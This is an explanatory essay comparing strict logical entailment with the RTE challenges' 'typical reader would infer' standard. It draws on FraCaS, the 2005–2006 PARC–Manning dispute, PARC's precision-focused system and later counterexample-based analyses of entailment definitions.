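# Strict logical entailment versus "a typical reader would infer" as the standard for textual inference

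## Two written standards for when one sentence follows from another

Textual inference means concluding one sentence from another in ordinary language. Linguists and logicians study it as part of the theory of meaning, and computer scientists use it to test language software. People also rely on it when they check whether each sentence of an AI system's written argument follows from the ones before. Researchers have written down two standards for "follows", which can give different answers even for everyday sentences. Suppose someone writes "Priya boiled the kettle and put a teabag in each of two mugs", and then concludes "Priya made tea". The conclusion follows by the standard of what a typical reader would infer, since nearly everyone who accepts the first sentence will believe the second. It does not follow by the strict standard, because the first sentence could be true and the second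 false. Priya might have been interrupted before she poured the water.

The premise is the text that a reader takes as given, and the hypothesis is the sentence that supposedly follows from it. A reader told that someone boiled a kettle and put teabags in mugs uses world knowledge to infer that the person made tea. World knowledge consists of facts about how things usually go, which the premise doesn't state. If we added that knowledge as a sentence, "anyone who boils a kettle and puts teabags in mugs goes on to make tea", the hypothesis would follow strictly. An unstated assumption that an inference needs in this way is a missing premise. This one is false as written, because people sometimes get called away before they make the tea, and many other assumptions that readers supply without noticing also have exceptions.

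Readers also infer what a speaker suggests or takes for granted. If Priya tells a guest that she drank some of the tea, the guest will gather that she left some. This suggestion is an implicature. Priya has not asserted it, and she could add "in fact I drank all of it" without contradicting herself. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted, and it survives when the sentence is negated. "Priya realised that the milk was sour" and "Priya didn't realise that the milk was sour" both presuppose that the milk was sour.

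In a longer argument, the conclusion of one inference often serves as a premise of the next. Each inference, from its premises to its conclusion, is called a step, and the person who accepts or rejects it is the checker. A false acceptance is passing a step that should fail, and a false rejection is failing a step that should pass. Whether a step should pass depends on what the writer meant to claim. Passing the tea step is a false acceptance if the writer was offering a proof, but not an error if the writer only meant to report what probably happened in the kitchen.

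### The strict standard and the FraCaS problems

Under the strict standard, a premise P entails a hypothesis H exactly when H is true in every possible situation in which P is true. In *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, Poliak (2020) quotes the version that formal linguists use, which uses models instead of situations. A model represents a situation mathematically, as a set of individuals and a record of which properties they have and which relations hold among them.

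Under this definition, a checker can reject an inference by finding a single situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis is false. The situation can be far-fetched, because the definition does not depend on likelihood. It also does not matter whether the premise is actually true.

The FraCaS test suite applies the standard to English sentences. Members of a European research project on computational semantics, which ran from January 1994 to March 1996, wrote its 346 small inference problems by hand. Each problem has one or more premises, and all but four have a yes-or-no question. The usual answers are "yes" if the premises guarantee the hypothesis, "no" if they rule it out, and "don't know" if they leave it open. In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, a machine-readable edition that also turns the questions into statements, MacCartney counts 180 "yes" problems, 94 "don't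 know" and 31 "no". The other 41 have answers that needed qualification or fell outside the scheme.

In problem 049, the premises that a Swede won a Nobel prize and that every Swede is a Scandinavian entail that a Scandinavian won a Nobel prize. But if we know only that a Scandinavian won and that every Swede is a Scandinavian, it does not follow that a Swede won, because the only Scandinavian winner could be a Dane. In *problem set 3*, a computational semantics exercise, students use Prover9, which searches for proofs, to establish the first result and Mace, which searches for counterexamples, to establish the second. Even if nearly all Scandinavian laureates had been Swedes, the strict answer to whether a Swede won would still be "don't know".

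In another FraCaS problem, a few committee members are from Sweden, and the question is whether at least a few are from Scandinavia. Any European reader could answer this from general knowledge, but FraCaS still includes the premises that all committee members are people and that all people from Sweden are from Scandinavia. Under the strict standard, world knowledge such as geography must be stated as a premise, because there are possible situations in which the borders are different.

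Many of the remaining problems come from small words such as "some" and "no". "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey". But "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report", since somebody may have finished it late. A reader in a hurry can easily miss that dropping a detail is safe in the positive sentence but not in the negative one.

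The FraCaS suite is less consistent in how it handles implicature and presupposition. One problem gives the premise "Few great tenors are poor" and asks whether there are great tenors who are poor. The official answer is "Not many", and MacCartney coded the problem as undefined. "Few" suggests that there are some, but it may not guarantee it. In another problem, the premise is "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract in 1992" and the conclusion is that ITEL won it. *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection* points out that this is a presupposition, which FraCaS treats as if it were a logical inference. The paper suggests a companion problem with "did not know", to record that the conclusion still follows when the premise is negated.

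Cooper, Chatzikyriakidis and Dobnik also worried that the FraCaS suite, whose original project included Cooper, recorded only experts' own intuitions. In *Testing the FraCaS test suite*, they describe giving 15 of the problems to 46 people, mostly University of Gothenburg employees whose first language was Swedish. They told participants to rely on no knowledge "that is not stated in the sentences". Participants agreed strongly with the official answers when these were "yes" or "no". Their answers varied most on the "don't know" problems, to which some answered "yes". The researchers thought these participants might have been using background knowledge despite the instructions. The 15 problems were chosen because they were interesting, so the results can't provide an error rate, but participants' errors tended towards accepting inferences that don't strictly follow, even though they had been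 told to judge strictly.

### The typical reader and the first RTE challenge

The second standard comes from the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, a competition for language software that Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. Seventeen groups had to decide, for each of 800 pairs of short texts, whether the first (the text) entailed the second (the hypothesis). The organisers' paper for the April workshop, printed in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), defines entailment as holding if the meaning of the hypothesis can be inferred from that of the text, "as would typically be interpreted by people". *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), the revised paper, states that a text T entails a hypothesis H when "typically, a human reading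 T would infer that H is most likely true". Later challenges adopted this wording.

The RTE definition replaces the strict standard's certainty with high probability, and it also makes entailment depend on what people would infer. Strict entailment can hold without anybody noticing it, as it does between the axioms of arithmetic and a theorem that takes a hundred pages to prove. Under the RTE definition, a conclusion that typical readers would not draw does not follow from the text, even if the logic behind it is sound.

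Dagan and colleagues had practical reasons for wanting such a definition. A program that answers questions has to recognise an answer however it is worded. To answer who painted "The Scream", it may have to infer that Munch did from a news report about the recovery of "Norway's most famous painting, 'The Scream' by Edvard Munch". A search engine likewise has to match a query about a relation between things with documents that express that relation differently. A program that summarises several articles should leave out a sentence that the others already entail, and a good translation and its reference translation should entail each other. Researchers had been working on this problem separately within each application, with little means of comparing their methods, and the organisers hoped that a common task would bring them together. None of these programs needs a proof. Someone who asks a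 search engine about a painting wants a passage that would satisfy a sensible reader, and a program that required certainty would discard most of the useful passages.

To serve that purpose, annotators built pairs in seven settings that imitated the successes and failures of real applications such as question answering, search, translation and reading comprehension. For question answering, they took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?", found a passage mentioning Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, and turned the question and answer into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". For paraphrase, they applied a machine-learned rewriting rule to a news sentence and kept the result even when it was silly. For example, "The girl was found in Drummondville" became "Drummondville contains the girl", which they labelled False. They aimed for equal numbers of True and False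 pairs in each setting.

The person who created each pair of texts judged it first. A second judge then saw only the two texts, without the article they came from. The two judges agreed on roughly 80% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.6, which the organisers called moderate. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. On an evenly split set, two judges who guessed would agree on 50% of pairs, so these judges achieved 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 0.6.

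They then discarded every pair on which the judges had disagreed, and one organiser removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. The filtering removed about a third of the pairs in all, leaving 567 for development and 800 for the test. Outsiders who later judged portions of the remaining data matched the official labels 91% to 96% of the time. The filtering contributed a lot to this high agreement. The definition appeals to what a human reader would typically infer, but the organisers had removed the pairs on which two readers differed, which might have shown how typical such inferences are. Linguists still objected to some of the remaining labels, and experts in logic and linguistics later re-rated answers from the third challenge.

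### Where the organisers let certainty go

The 2005 paper left any serious comparison with formal theories of entailment out of scope, but the 2006 version begins one. Dagan and colleagues give the classical definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every circumstance in which the text is true, and observe that it often agrees with their own. Under both definitions, for example, if iTunes software has seen strong sales in Europe, it follows that there are strong sales for iTunes in Europe. But their definition also admits hypotheses whose truth is "highly plausible, for most practical purposes, rather than certain".

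In one example, the premise describes the Republic of Yemen as "an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state" and rules out giving up any of its territory. The hypothesis is that the national language of Yemen is Arabic, and the official label is True. The strict answer is "don't know", because the premise doesn't mention language and a country could count itself Arab but adopt another national language. The hypothesis would follow if one added the premise that every Arab state has Arabic as its national language, and a checker could then check whether that premise is true.

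The organisers list three more True pairs in which the entailment is uncertain, each for a different reason. One text describes a 1993 shootout at Guadalajara airport that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers concede that he might have survived into 1994. In the second text, the government claims that two out of three Americans are fat, and the hypothesis presents the figure as fact. The third text dates the first settlements at Jakarta to "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD", and the hypothesis leaves out "perhaps". The inference about the cardinal is about as safe as an uncertain inference can be. The Jakarta inference is much weaker, since a historian who writes "perhaps" has declined to call the date likely, and it is hard to see how a reader could conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

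The guidelines tried to limit this latitude. The text had to support the whole hypothesis, and annotators were to avoid pairs where the inference had a positive probability that was "not clearly very high". They could assume common background knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive who is an employee, but not highly specific facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for Overture, a search company. FraCaS would have required a written premise even for the fact that a chief executive is an employee.

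Later challenges split the False label in two, and by the fourth and fifth, as Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues note, a pair could be labelled an entailment, a contradiction or neither. The labels now resembled the three FraCaS answers, but the standard was still what a typical reader would infer. The *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009) from NIST, the American standards institute that had taken over the challenge, tell annotators to assume entailment even where it is "just very probable rather than certain". "John purchased the book" therefore entails that he paid for it, but "Mary criticized the proposal" does not entail that she rejected it unless there is strong reason to think so.

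NIST also ruled that common knowledge could supplement a text but could not support a hypothesis by itself. In one example, the text dates the recovery of a space capsule to the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing, and the hypothesis is that mankind first touched the moon in 1969. Most readers know that this is true, but the label is "unknown" because the year cannot be inferred from the text. The rule is sensible but awkward to apply to the Yemen example. A reader who already knows that Yemenis speak Arabic will accept the hypothesis whatever the premise contains, and neither the reader nor anyone looking at the label can easily tell how much the word "Arab" contributed to that judgment.

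The fifth challenge still had small gaps of this sort. Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, examined about twenty of its pairs and found several "yes" labels that do not strictly hold. In one pair, the text says India's child malnourishment levels are "on a par with" those of Eritrea and Burkina Faso, and the hypothesis gives all three countries the same rate. In another, a Canadian politician drops out of a leadership race in order to back Bob Rae, and the hypothesis calls him a supporter of Rae. Clark remarks that, strictly, the politician had only planned to back Rae and might have died in the meantime, although the text goes on to quote him praising Rae warmly. These pairs show that readers barely notice when they fill in a missing step. They do not show how common such labels were, because Clark picked pairs he found interesting,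 mostly ones that his own system had got wrong.

A hypothesis can pass the strict test and fail the typical-reader test, so the typical-reader standard is not simply a looser version of the strict one. The NIST guidelines give the text "Yesterday 30 people were killed in a train accident near London" and the hypothesis "27 people died in a train accident". If number words mean "at least", the hypothesis is true whenever the text is, so it passes the strict test. But the guidelines tell annotators to assume that both sentences describe the same accident and to treat them as contradictory reports of the death toll.

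Ordinary readers would surely agree with the guidelines, since they take "27" to mean exactly 27. On one well-known account, "exactly" is an implicature, which a speaker can cancel by adding "in fact, thirty did". A checker who accepts that account and applies the strict standard must count the guidelines' verdict as a false rejection. Other semanticists treat exactness as part of the number word's meaning, and on their account the hypothesis fails the strict standard too. The definition in terms of possible situations can't be used to choose between these accounts, because it applies only after someone has decided what the sentences mean.

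## The 2005–2006 dispute over local textual inference

As Poliak points out, the organisers of the first RTE challenge described their task definition as "clearly not mature yet" and hoped that participants' comments would help to shape it. Two months after the challenge workshop, three linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) responded with *Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005). They welcomed the idea of testing software's understanding of language separately from its ability to cope with facts about the world. But they thought the organisers should define more precisely what counts as knowledge of language, and they considered several of the official labels wrong. In 2006, Christopher Manning, who taught computer science and linguistics at Stanford, defended the appeal to ordinary people's judgment, and the PARC linguists replied the same year.

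### What a writer is committed to

Zaenen and colleagues started from the writer, whereas the RTE definition relies on what a typical reader would infer. Someone who writes that the earth is flat may be lying or misinformed. A reader can't tell this from the sentence, but can tell that the writer has presented the claim as true. Zaenen and colleagues therefore proposed assuming that the writer is trustworthy and asking only what she has committed herself to.

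A writer is committed to whatever her assertions entail. If she writes "Bill murdered John", she is committed to Bill having killed John, because murder is a kind of killing. Such entailments match the strict standard.

A writer is also committed to what her sentences presuppose, as "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" presupposes that Bush was right. Zaenen and colleagues call this conventional implicature, since some of them had argued earlier that presupposition and conventional implicature did not need separate names. Journalists use it to give background. A reporter who writes that Hanssen, "who sold FBI secrets to the Russians", could face the death penalty tells readers about the sale without making it the news. Sentence structure is a poor guide to these commitments. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the writer to Ames's success, while "According to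 the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not.

Finally, readers expect a cooperative writer to say as much as she knows. If she writes "Some soldiers were killed", they conclude that some survived. This is a conversational implicature, like the guest's inference that Priya left some of the tea. Zaenen and colleagues conceded that such inferences may be wrong, especially when the reader has only a single sentence without context. They still thought it reasonable to count general implicatures, unless the sentence itself cancels them. They excluded implicatures that depend on a particular occasion, such as an employer's inference that a candidate is weak because the letter of recommendation praises only the candidate's handwriting.

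They added a small amount of shared world knowledge to these commitments. Nearly everything people write depends on a common calendar and ordinary geometry, and it is hard to say whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday is knowledge of language or of the world. They also saw no point in excluding stable, widely available facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq, but they wanted the organisers to define this knowledge more explicitly.

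The PARC authors therefore wanted the task to include more than strict entailment. They accepted the inference from "Some soldiers were killed" to "Not all the soldiers were killed", which a strict checker has to reject. They wanted a more developed version of the task to distinguish this kind of inference from the other kinds.

Each RTE pair was a single inference, so nobody had to ask what happens when different kinds of inference are chained. Suppose an argument starts from "All the soldiers were killed". Given that there were soldiers, it follows strictly that some soldiers were killed. A reader who saw only that second sentence would infer that not all of them were, which contradicts the first. The implicature depends on the assumption that the writer would have said "all" if she had known it to be true, and the first sentence shows that she did know. A checker who looks at each step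 separately, without recording which kind of inference it is, could pass both.

### The pairs they objected to

Zaenen and colleagues went through examples from the challenge's development data. In one pair officially labeled True, the text says that green cards "are becoming more difficult to obtain", and the hypothesis says that a green card is now difficult to get. But something that is becoming more difficult can still be easy if it was very easy before. In another True pair, the text says that hippos "come into conflict with people quite often", and the hypothesis says that they attack humans. "Conflict" is broader than "attack", since a hippo that eats a farmer's crops is in conflict with him even if it never touches him. Zaenen and colleagues allowed that someone who knows a lot about hippos might reasonably equate the two.

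Zaenen and colleagues called these labels plain errors. They are errors by the strict standard, but less clearly so under the definition the annotators had to apply, which asked whether a typical reader would think the hypothesis most likely true. Newspapers seldom report that something easy has become slightly less easy, and many readers who hear of hippos in conflict with people will picture an attack. Zaenen and colleagues did not ask any readers what they would infer. Their two complaints are better criticisms of the definition than of the annotators who followed it.

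A third pair is harder to defend. The text reports that a statement "said to be from al Qaida" claimed that the group had killed one American and kidnapped another in Riyadh. The hypothesis says that a US citizen working in Riyadh has been kidnapped, and the label is True. Zaenen and colleagues pointed out that a reader who trusts the journalist need not trust the people she quotes, and that a journalist may choose the word "claim" to show doubt. Here the reader would have to trust both whoever attributed the statement to al Qaida and al Qaida itself. The hypothesis also adds that the victim was working in Riyadh. The critics didn't mention this addition, which is easy to miss because most readers would guess that an American in Riyadh was there for work.

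Some of the problems came from how the organisers collected the data. Annotators often paired sentences from different news reports of the same event, and two journalists may judge the same facts differently. One wrote that the White House "failed to act" on the threat from al Qaida before September 2001, and another that it "ignored" the threat. The pair is labelled True, but officials can discuss a threat for months without agreeing on a response, and so fail to act without ignoring it. Zaenen and colleagues observed that both sentences entail that the White House did not act, but that neither entails the other. They made the same point about a report that "catalogues" ten missed opportunities and one that "lists" them. A reader who sees that two sentences describe the same event can easily mistake one for a consequence of the other.

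Their most damaging objection concerns world knowledge, because it doesn't depend on accepting their own standard. In one pair, the text is about a farmer who had been in contact with cows suffering from BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease". The hypothesis is that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease, and the label is True. BSE can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination, so the reader needs to know that the long phrase is the name of a disease. In the other pair, the text is about Kurt Cobain, the leader of the band Nirvana, and includes a reference to his "Teen Spirit" coda. The hypothesis is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, and the label is False. It seems inconsistent to let the reader know the full name of the disease but not the full name of the song, especially since more people in 2005 could probably have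 named the song than spelled out BSE.

At least one objection is weaker. In a pair labelled True, female employees are suing Wal-Mart, claiming that it kept them out of management jobs because they are women, and the hypothesis is that Wal-Mart is being sued for sexual discrimination. Zaenen and colleagues thought this inference required specialised legal knowledge and asked how discrimination differs from harassment. But keeping people out of jobs because they are women is what most English speakers mean by sexual discrimination, so readers don't need legal training to make the inference.

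### Their proposal for constructed pairs

The organisers had wanted both sentences of a pair to come from real text, but Zaenen and colleagues proposed dropping that requirement. Articles about the same event often come from the same newswire and present the information similarly. As a result, many ways of expressing an idea rarely appear. They suggested keeping the news pairs and adding invented ones that each test a particular relation, such as what follows from "didn't realize". They expected people to object that invented sentences are artificial. They replied that separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world is already artificial, and that researchers will not solve the problem without first dividing it into manageable parts.

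Lecture slides from the University of Washington include an invented pair, credited to a 2005 workshop paper and a PARC collection. The text is "Legally, John could drive" and the hypothesis is "John drove". A program that answers "yes" has an obvious fault, and its designers know where to look for it. But these two sentences wouldn't appear together in a newspaper, and a high score on invented pairs doesn't show that a program can handle the sentences its users will give it. For that reason, the PARC researchers seem right to have wanted to add to the news pairs rather than replace them.

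### Manning's defence of ordinary judgment

Manning's reply has the same main title as the paper it answers. The PARC authors asked in their subtitle whether local textual inference could be "defined or circumscribed". Manning answers in the reply's subtitle that it is "hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it", and that language technology needs it. Manning lists the reply in *Papers and publications* as a Stanford manuscript from 2006.

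He argued from practical applications. Someone searching for the effect of cell phones on male fertility would want to find an article reporting that mobile phones can lower a man's sperm count, even though the query and the article share only the word "phones". If a customer writes to a company that his Squeezebox, a music player, regularly skips during playback, the company should be able to conclude that he has set it up and can hear music through it. And if a text says that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and took the helm in 1992, a program that collects facts about executives should record that he has been Nokia's chief executive.

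A strict checker could find a gap in at least two of these. The customer might be passing on a relative's complaint, and "the helm" might mean the chairmanship. But a support desk that treated every such possibility as open would waste the customer's time, and the customer will correct a wrong guess.

According to Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, Manning also held that untrained annotators should find the task natural, and that software should model the inferences people make in practice. He did not think researchers should prescribe which inferences are permitted. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) lists, among the arguments against treating the task as purely semantic, Manning's view in the same reply that standard theories of linguistic semantics sometimes do not suit it.

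If a program is meant to serve ordinary users, they are surely the right people to judge whether it has understood them, but they disagree with each other. Zhou and colleagues make this point with examples in which 100 people judged the same pair of sentences. When the premise was "Look, there's a legend here" and the hypothesis was "See, there is a well known hero here", 57 said that the hypothesis followed and 42 said that the premise left it open.

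In practice Manning was closer to his critics than the subtitles suggest. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), written for a talk that April, described software that would draw conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense it needed. In his example, Romano Prodi meets George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. Manning wanted the software to conclude that Bush has met Prodi and that the US has farming subsidies. He wrote that it would be "a big mistake" to conclude that Bush abolished subsidies in Europe.

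The PARC categories give the same three results. It follows from what the writer asserts that the meeting took place. She presupposes that the subsidies exist, since otherwise there would be nothing to abolish. She does not commit herself to saying that anyone abolished them, because people can discuss a measure without adopting it.

Manning even planned to use such distinctions. His design first matched the parts of the two texts, then looked for features that mark valid or invalid patterns of inference, and passed those features to a statistical classifier. Zaenen and colleagues had similarly argued that researchers who knew about these subtle differences would design better features. They doubted that programs would soon learn the differences from data alone.

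### Where the two sides disagreed

Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen called their 2006 reply *Circumscribing is not excluding*. The title fairly describes their earlier position, since the 2005 paper distinguished kinds of inference and admitted most of them. Around the same time, researchers at PARC defined local textual inference as deciding whether one text can be "strictly or plausibly" inferred from another, or is contradicted by it.

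In his lecture *Word Play*, Karttunen (2007) illustrates the difference between strict and plausible inference with the sentence "The president was able to attend the meeting". A reader with no reason to think otherwise is "entitled" to conclude that he attended, though the writer can still add "but decided not to" without contradicting herself. It would follow strictly from "managed to attend" that he attended, and from "was not able to attend" that he didn't.

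A typical reader would draw the conclusion from either "was able to" or "managed to", and an annotator who can only answer True or False will give both the same label. A checker has a reason to treat them differently. If a later step depends on the president having been in the room, "managed to" entails that he was, while "was able to" requires the further premise that he did what he was able to do.

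The two sides seem hardly to have differed in practice on whether to sort inferences into kinds, because researchers in Manning's own group did it too. The Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* divides the True pairs of the first RTE challenge into entailed and implied. A hypothesis is entailed if there is "no reasonable world" in which the text is true and the hypothesis false, and otherwise it is implied. Hypotheses that rest on a quotation count as implied, because a person can say something false. The group's *dev2 error analysis*, a spreadsheet covering part of the development data, lists 78 True pairs as entailed and 55 as plausible, its word for implied. So about four in ten of these pairs did not meet the strict standard, even after the group had relaxed it with the word "reasonable". The 55 include the pair about phones and fertility that Manning used, in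 slightly different words, to show why the technology matters.

The distinction also helped predict which pairs software would tend to get wrong. One of the two programs in the spreadsheet recognised 55 of the 78 entailed pairs but only 26 of the 55 plausible ones. The other did well on both kinds mainly because it answered "True" to most pairs, including most of the False ones.

The groups that sorted the inferences still disagreed. The Stanford group marked the step from "failed to act" to "ignored" as entailed, commenting that the two phrases are the same. Zaenen and colleagues treated the pair as a standard example of two sentences that do not entail each other.

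The Stanford researchers also classed a worse pair as entailed, which the official annotators had labelled True. The text mentions "Merrill Lynch and Co. and Smith Barney, now a unit of Citigroup", and in the hypothesis both firms are part of Citigroup. Only Smith Barney was, as the singular "a unit" suggests. Seeing the mistake takes little knowledge of linguistics, but it is easy to miss on a first reading.

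The two sides disagreed about who may judge an inference. An untrained reader is the best authority on what she would infer, and no linguist can correct her about it. The PARC authors asked whether a writer could take back what a text suggests without contradiction, and they answered by analysing words and constructions. But untrained annotators could answer that question too, since most English speakers can say whether "The president was able to attend but decided not to" makes sense. This would be a natural task in Manning's sense, and it would produce the distinction that the PARC authors wanted.

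The two sides differed most over the purpose of a label. Manning wanted to know whether a program would be useful to the people who rely on it, and they can accept an inference that is nearly always right. Zaenen and colleagues wanted to know whether a program understood language, and a pair that the program might get right by knowing about hippos could not show that. Neither side considered a person checking a long argument, who has to know what the writer may build on in the next step. She can't learn this from a label that only records that people tend to agree, but a label that separates strict from plausible inferences comes closer to showing it.

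### The PARC system in the third challenge

In 2007 PARC entered the third RTE challenge with a program built on the narrower view. Its nine designers included all three people who wrote the 2005 paper. Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues (2007) explain in *Precision-focused Textual Inference* that the program answers "yes" only if the hypothesis follows logically from the text and the knowledge of language they had built in. It does not look for a likely scenario that would connect the text to the hypothesis. They called that approach "clearly very useful", though, and suggested it as a backup for cases the formal method could not settle.

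The program first translates both texts into a formal record of what their writers are committed to. For "John forgot to buy milk", the record includes the fact that John did not buy milk. For "Bush claimed that Iraq possessed WMDs", the record has two compartments, one for the writer's own commitments, which include that Bush exists and made the claim, and one for the situation according to Bush, which includes the weapons. The program does not move anything from the second compartment to the first merely because Bush said it, so this design provides a principled basis for rejecting the al Qaida pair.

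Next, the program matches the concepts in the two records and works out which is more specific, mostly with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. If the text is "There is a woman in the room" and the hypothesis is "There is a person in the room", the program accepts the hypothesis, because every woman is a person. If the hypothesis is "There is no person in the room", it reports a contradiction. Otherwise it answers "unknown". The challenge that year allowed only "yes" or "no", so the designers converted both contradictions and unknowns to "no".

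The test data contained 410 pairs with the official label "yes". The strict version of the program labeled 31 pairs "yes", 25 of them correctly. It did best on question answering, with 9 right out of 10. The designers also entered a looser version, which could match verbs that WordNet does not connect and could ignore one unsupported part of the hypothesis. It labeled 52 pairs "yes", 37 of them correctly. Only 12 of the 21 additional "yes" labels were correct, which is little better than chance, since about half of all the pairs had the official label "yes".

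The strict version missed 385 of the pairs labelled "yes", partly because of gaps in its knowledge of English and partly because some labels relied on inferences that go beyond the strict standard. For example, the program could not match "the Boston team" with "the team from Boston", and WordNet lacked many of the synonyms it needed. The published totals do not separate the two causes, so they don't show how many labels lacked strict support. They do show that a program that rarely answered "yes" could be right about four times out of five when it did. That can be useful in question answering, where no answer may be better than a wrong one. *PARC's Bridge question answering system* (Bobrow, Cheslow and colleagues, 2007) describes an application of the same technology to question answering.

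The strict program was lenient about ambiguity. It accepted a pair if any reading of the text entailed any reading of the hypothesis. "The plane is dry" therefore entailed "The level is dry", because both nouns can refer to a flat surface. This rule is sensible for a single pair, where each sentence helps to settle the meaning of the other. It would be unreliable in a longer argument, where one step could be valid only if "plane" means a surface and the next only if it means an aircraft. A checker who looked for a favourable reading of each step would accept both.

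The designers analysed two of the program's six false acceptances. In one, the text says that the US sought the release of hostages, and the program accepted the hypothesis that hostages were released. Its dictionary did not yet mark "seek" as a verb whose object may never come about. In the other, the text says that a school separates girls and boys during sex education, and the hypothesis is "Girls and boys are segregated in high school". The program treated the hypothesis as a less specific version of the text because it doesn't mention sex education. But people naturally take it to mean that the school always separates them, a much stronger claim. The designers noted that the program's "yes" would have been correct if the hypothesis had contained the word "sometimes".

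## Both definitions tested by counterexample

The dispute of 2005 and 2006 was mostly about particular labels and how to sort them. In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues examined the definitions themselves. They argue that annotators who follow a flawed definition exactly can produce labels that everyone agrees are wrong. They test a definition by looking for a pair of sentences on which it gives the wrong answer, then revise it to handle that pair and look for another. They rely on their own judgment about which answers are wrong, and often support it by asking what someone using a search engine would want to find.

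### Definitions from logic

The simplest candidate is material implication, which elementary logic textbooks use to represent "if … then". Logicians write it as T ⊃ H, where T is the premise and H the hypothesis. They count it as false only when T is true and H is false. It therefore holds between any two true sentences, so "Albany is the capital of New York" would entail "Austin is the capital of Texas". It also holds whenever the premise is false, so "Oswego is the capital of New York" would entail "El Paso is the capital of Texas".

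The strict standard excludes these pairs because American history could have gone differently, leaving Albany the capital of New York but Austin not the capital of Texas. In symbols, the standard is □(T ⊃ H), where the box means "in every possible situation". Korman and colleagues reject it because of what it implies about contradictions and tautologies, which are sentences that cannot be false. Oswego cannot both be and not be the capital of New York, so there is no situation in which that contradiction is true and "El Paso is the capital of Texas" is false. The contradiction therefore entails the claim about El Paso, along with every other claim. Every premise also entails that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas, since no situation makes that false.

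These results would be a nuisance in a search engine but do less harm in checking an argument. A step from contradictory premises cannot lead from truth to falsehood, because the premises are never all true. The error is in the premises, so a strict checker has to look for contradictions among them. Otherwise she would have no grounds for rejecting anything the writer concluded from them.

The natural remedy is to require some connection between premise and hypothesis. Under relevant implication, T must strictly imply H, and the deduction of H must use everything in T. This excludes the tautology about El Paso, which anyone can prove without mentioning Oswego. Korman and colleagues reply with a case where T is a set of axioms and H is a theorem whose proof uses all of them and takes at least 100 steps. This is clearly relevant implication, but no ordinary reader of the axioms would see that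 the theorem follows. The definition would even admit theorems that nobody has proved yet, and any whose proofs are too hard for humans.

In all these failures, a reader could believe the premise without believing the hypothesis. Korman and colleagues therefore try a definition that rules this out: □∀x[believes(x, T) ⊃ believes(x, H)], or "necessarily, anyone who believes T believes H". This definition is too demanding. "There are Algerians in France" seems to follow from "There are Algerians in Paris", but someone who thinks Paris is in Italy could believe the second sentence and not the first. The definition is also too permissive if, as seems plausible, nobody can believe an outright contradiction. "Something is green and nothing is green" would then count as entailing "El Paso is the capital of Texas", because nobody could believe the first sentence without believing the second if nobody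 could believe the first at all.

Combining this condition with relevance does not help. The Algerian pair still fails, and Korman and colleagues construct a new counterexample by adding the contradiction about green things to both the axioms and the theorem. Nobody can believe the new premise, so the belief condition holds trivially, and the 100-step proof satisfies the relevance condition.

The strict standard also rejects the Algerian pair, since Paris could have belonged to another country. But a strict checker can fix this by adding the premise that Paris is in France, so the pair is a weaker objection to the strict standard than to the definition in terms of belief. The strict standard does require checkers to write down premises that most readers would supply without noticing.

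### Definitions from what readers infer

Korman and colleagues think the organisers of the RTE challenges were right to define entailment by what readers infer. Nobody who reads about Oswego infers anything about El Paso, so those pairs fail, as they should. Most readers know where Paris is, so the Algerian pair passes. The definition also covers implicatures. For example, readers infer from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some died.

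The RTE definition requires only that a person reading the text (T) would infer that the hypothesis (H) is most likely true. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something right now". Requiring the reader to infer H from T excludes this case, but not "All your base are belong to us", from which most people would infer that the author is not a native English speaker. They infer this from the grammar rather than from what the sentence claims. Korman and colleagues therefore require the reader to infer the proposition that H expresses from the proposition that T expresses, meaning what the sentence claims. This also explains why "She is a German politician" follows from "Angela Merkel is the Chancellor of Germany" only if "she" refers to Merkel.

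The organisers' 2005 workshop definition already referred to meanings, but it required only that the meaning of H "can be inferred" from that of T. Korman and colleagues object that a mathematician can infer the theorem from the axioms, and that a confused person can infer from "Tom is from Paris" that Tom is from Italy. The objection about Tom is uncharitable, since people normally use "can be inferred" to mean "can be correctly inferred".

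Their next pair has the premise "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" and the hypothesis that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. The hypothesis seems to follow, but readers would not typically infer it, because most have never heard of ablutophobia. So Korman and colleagues replace "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring". Roughly, a person is justified in an inference if it is reasonable given what she knows, whether or not she makes it.

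They concede in a footnote that there is a simpler repair, suggested by a referee. The definition could describe a person who reads both sentences, who would see at once that Charles is not afraid of baths. The RTE annotators did read both sentences, so the organisers may have meant this all along.

A better reason for adding "justified", which Korman and colleagues do not give, is that typical readers sometimes make mistakes. Many would probably conclude, as the Stanford researchers did, that Merrill Lynch and Smith Barney were both part of Citigroup. If enough readers make this mistake, the hypothesis follows by the typical-reader standard. Requiring the inference to be justified lets a careful judge overrule them.

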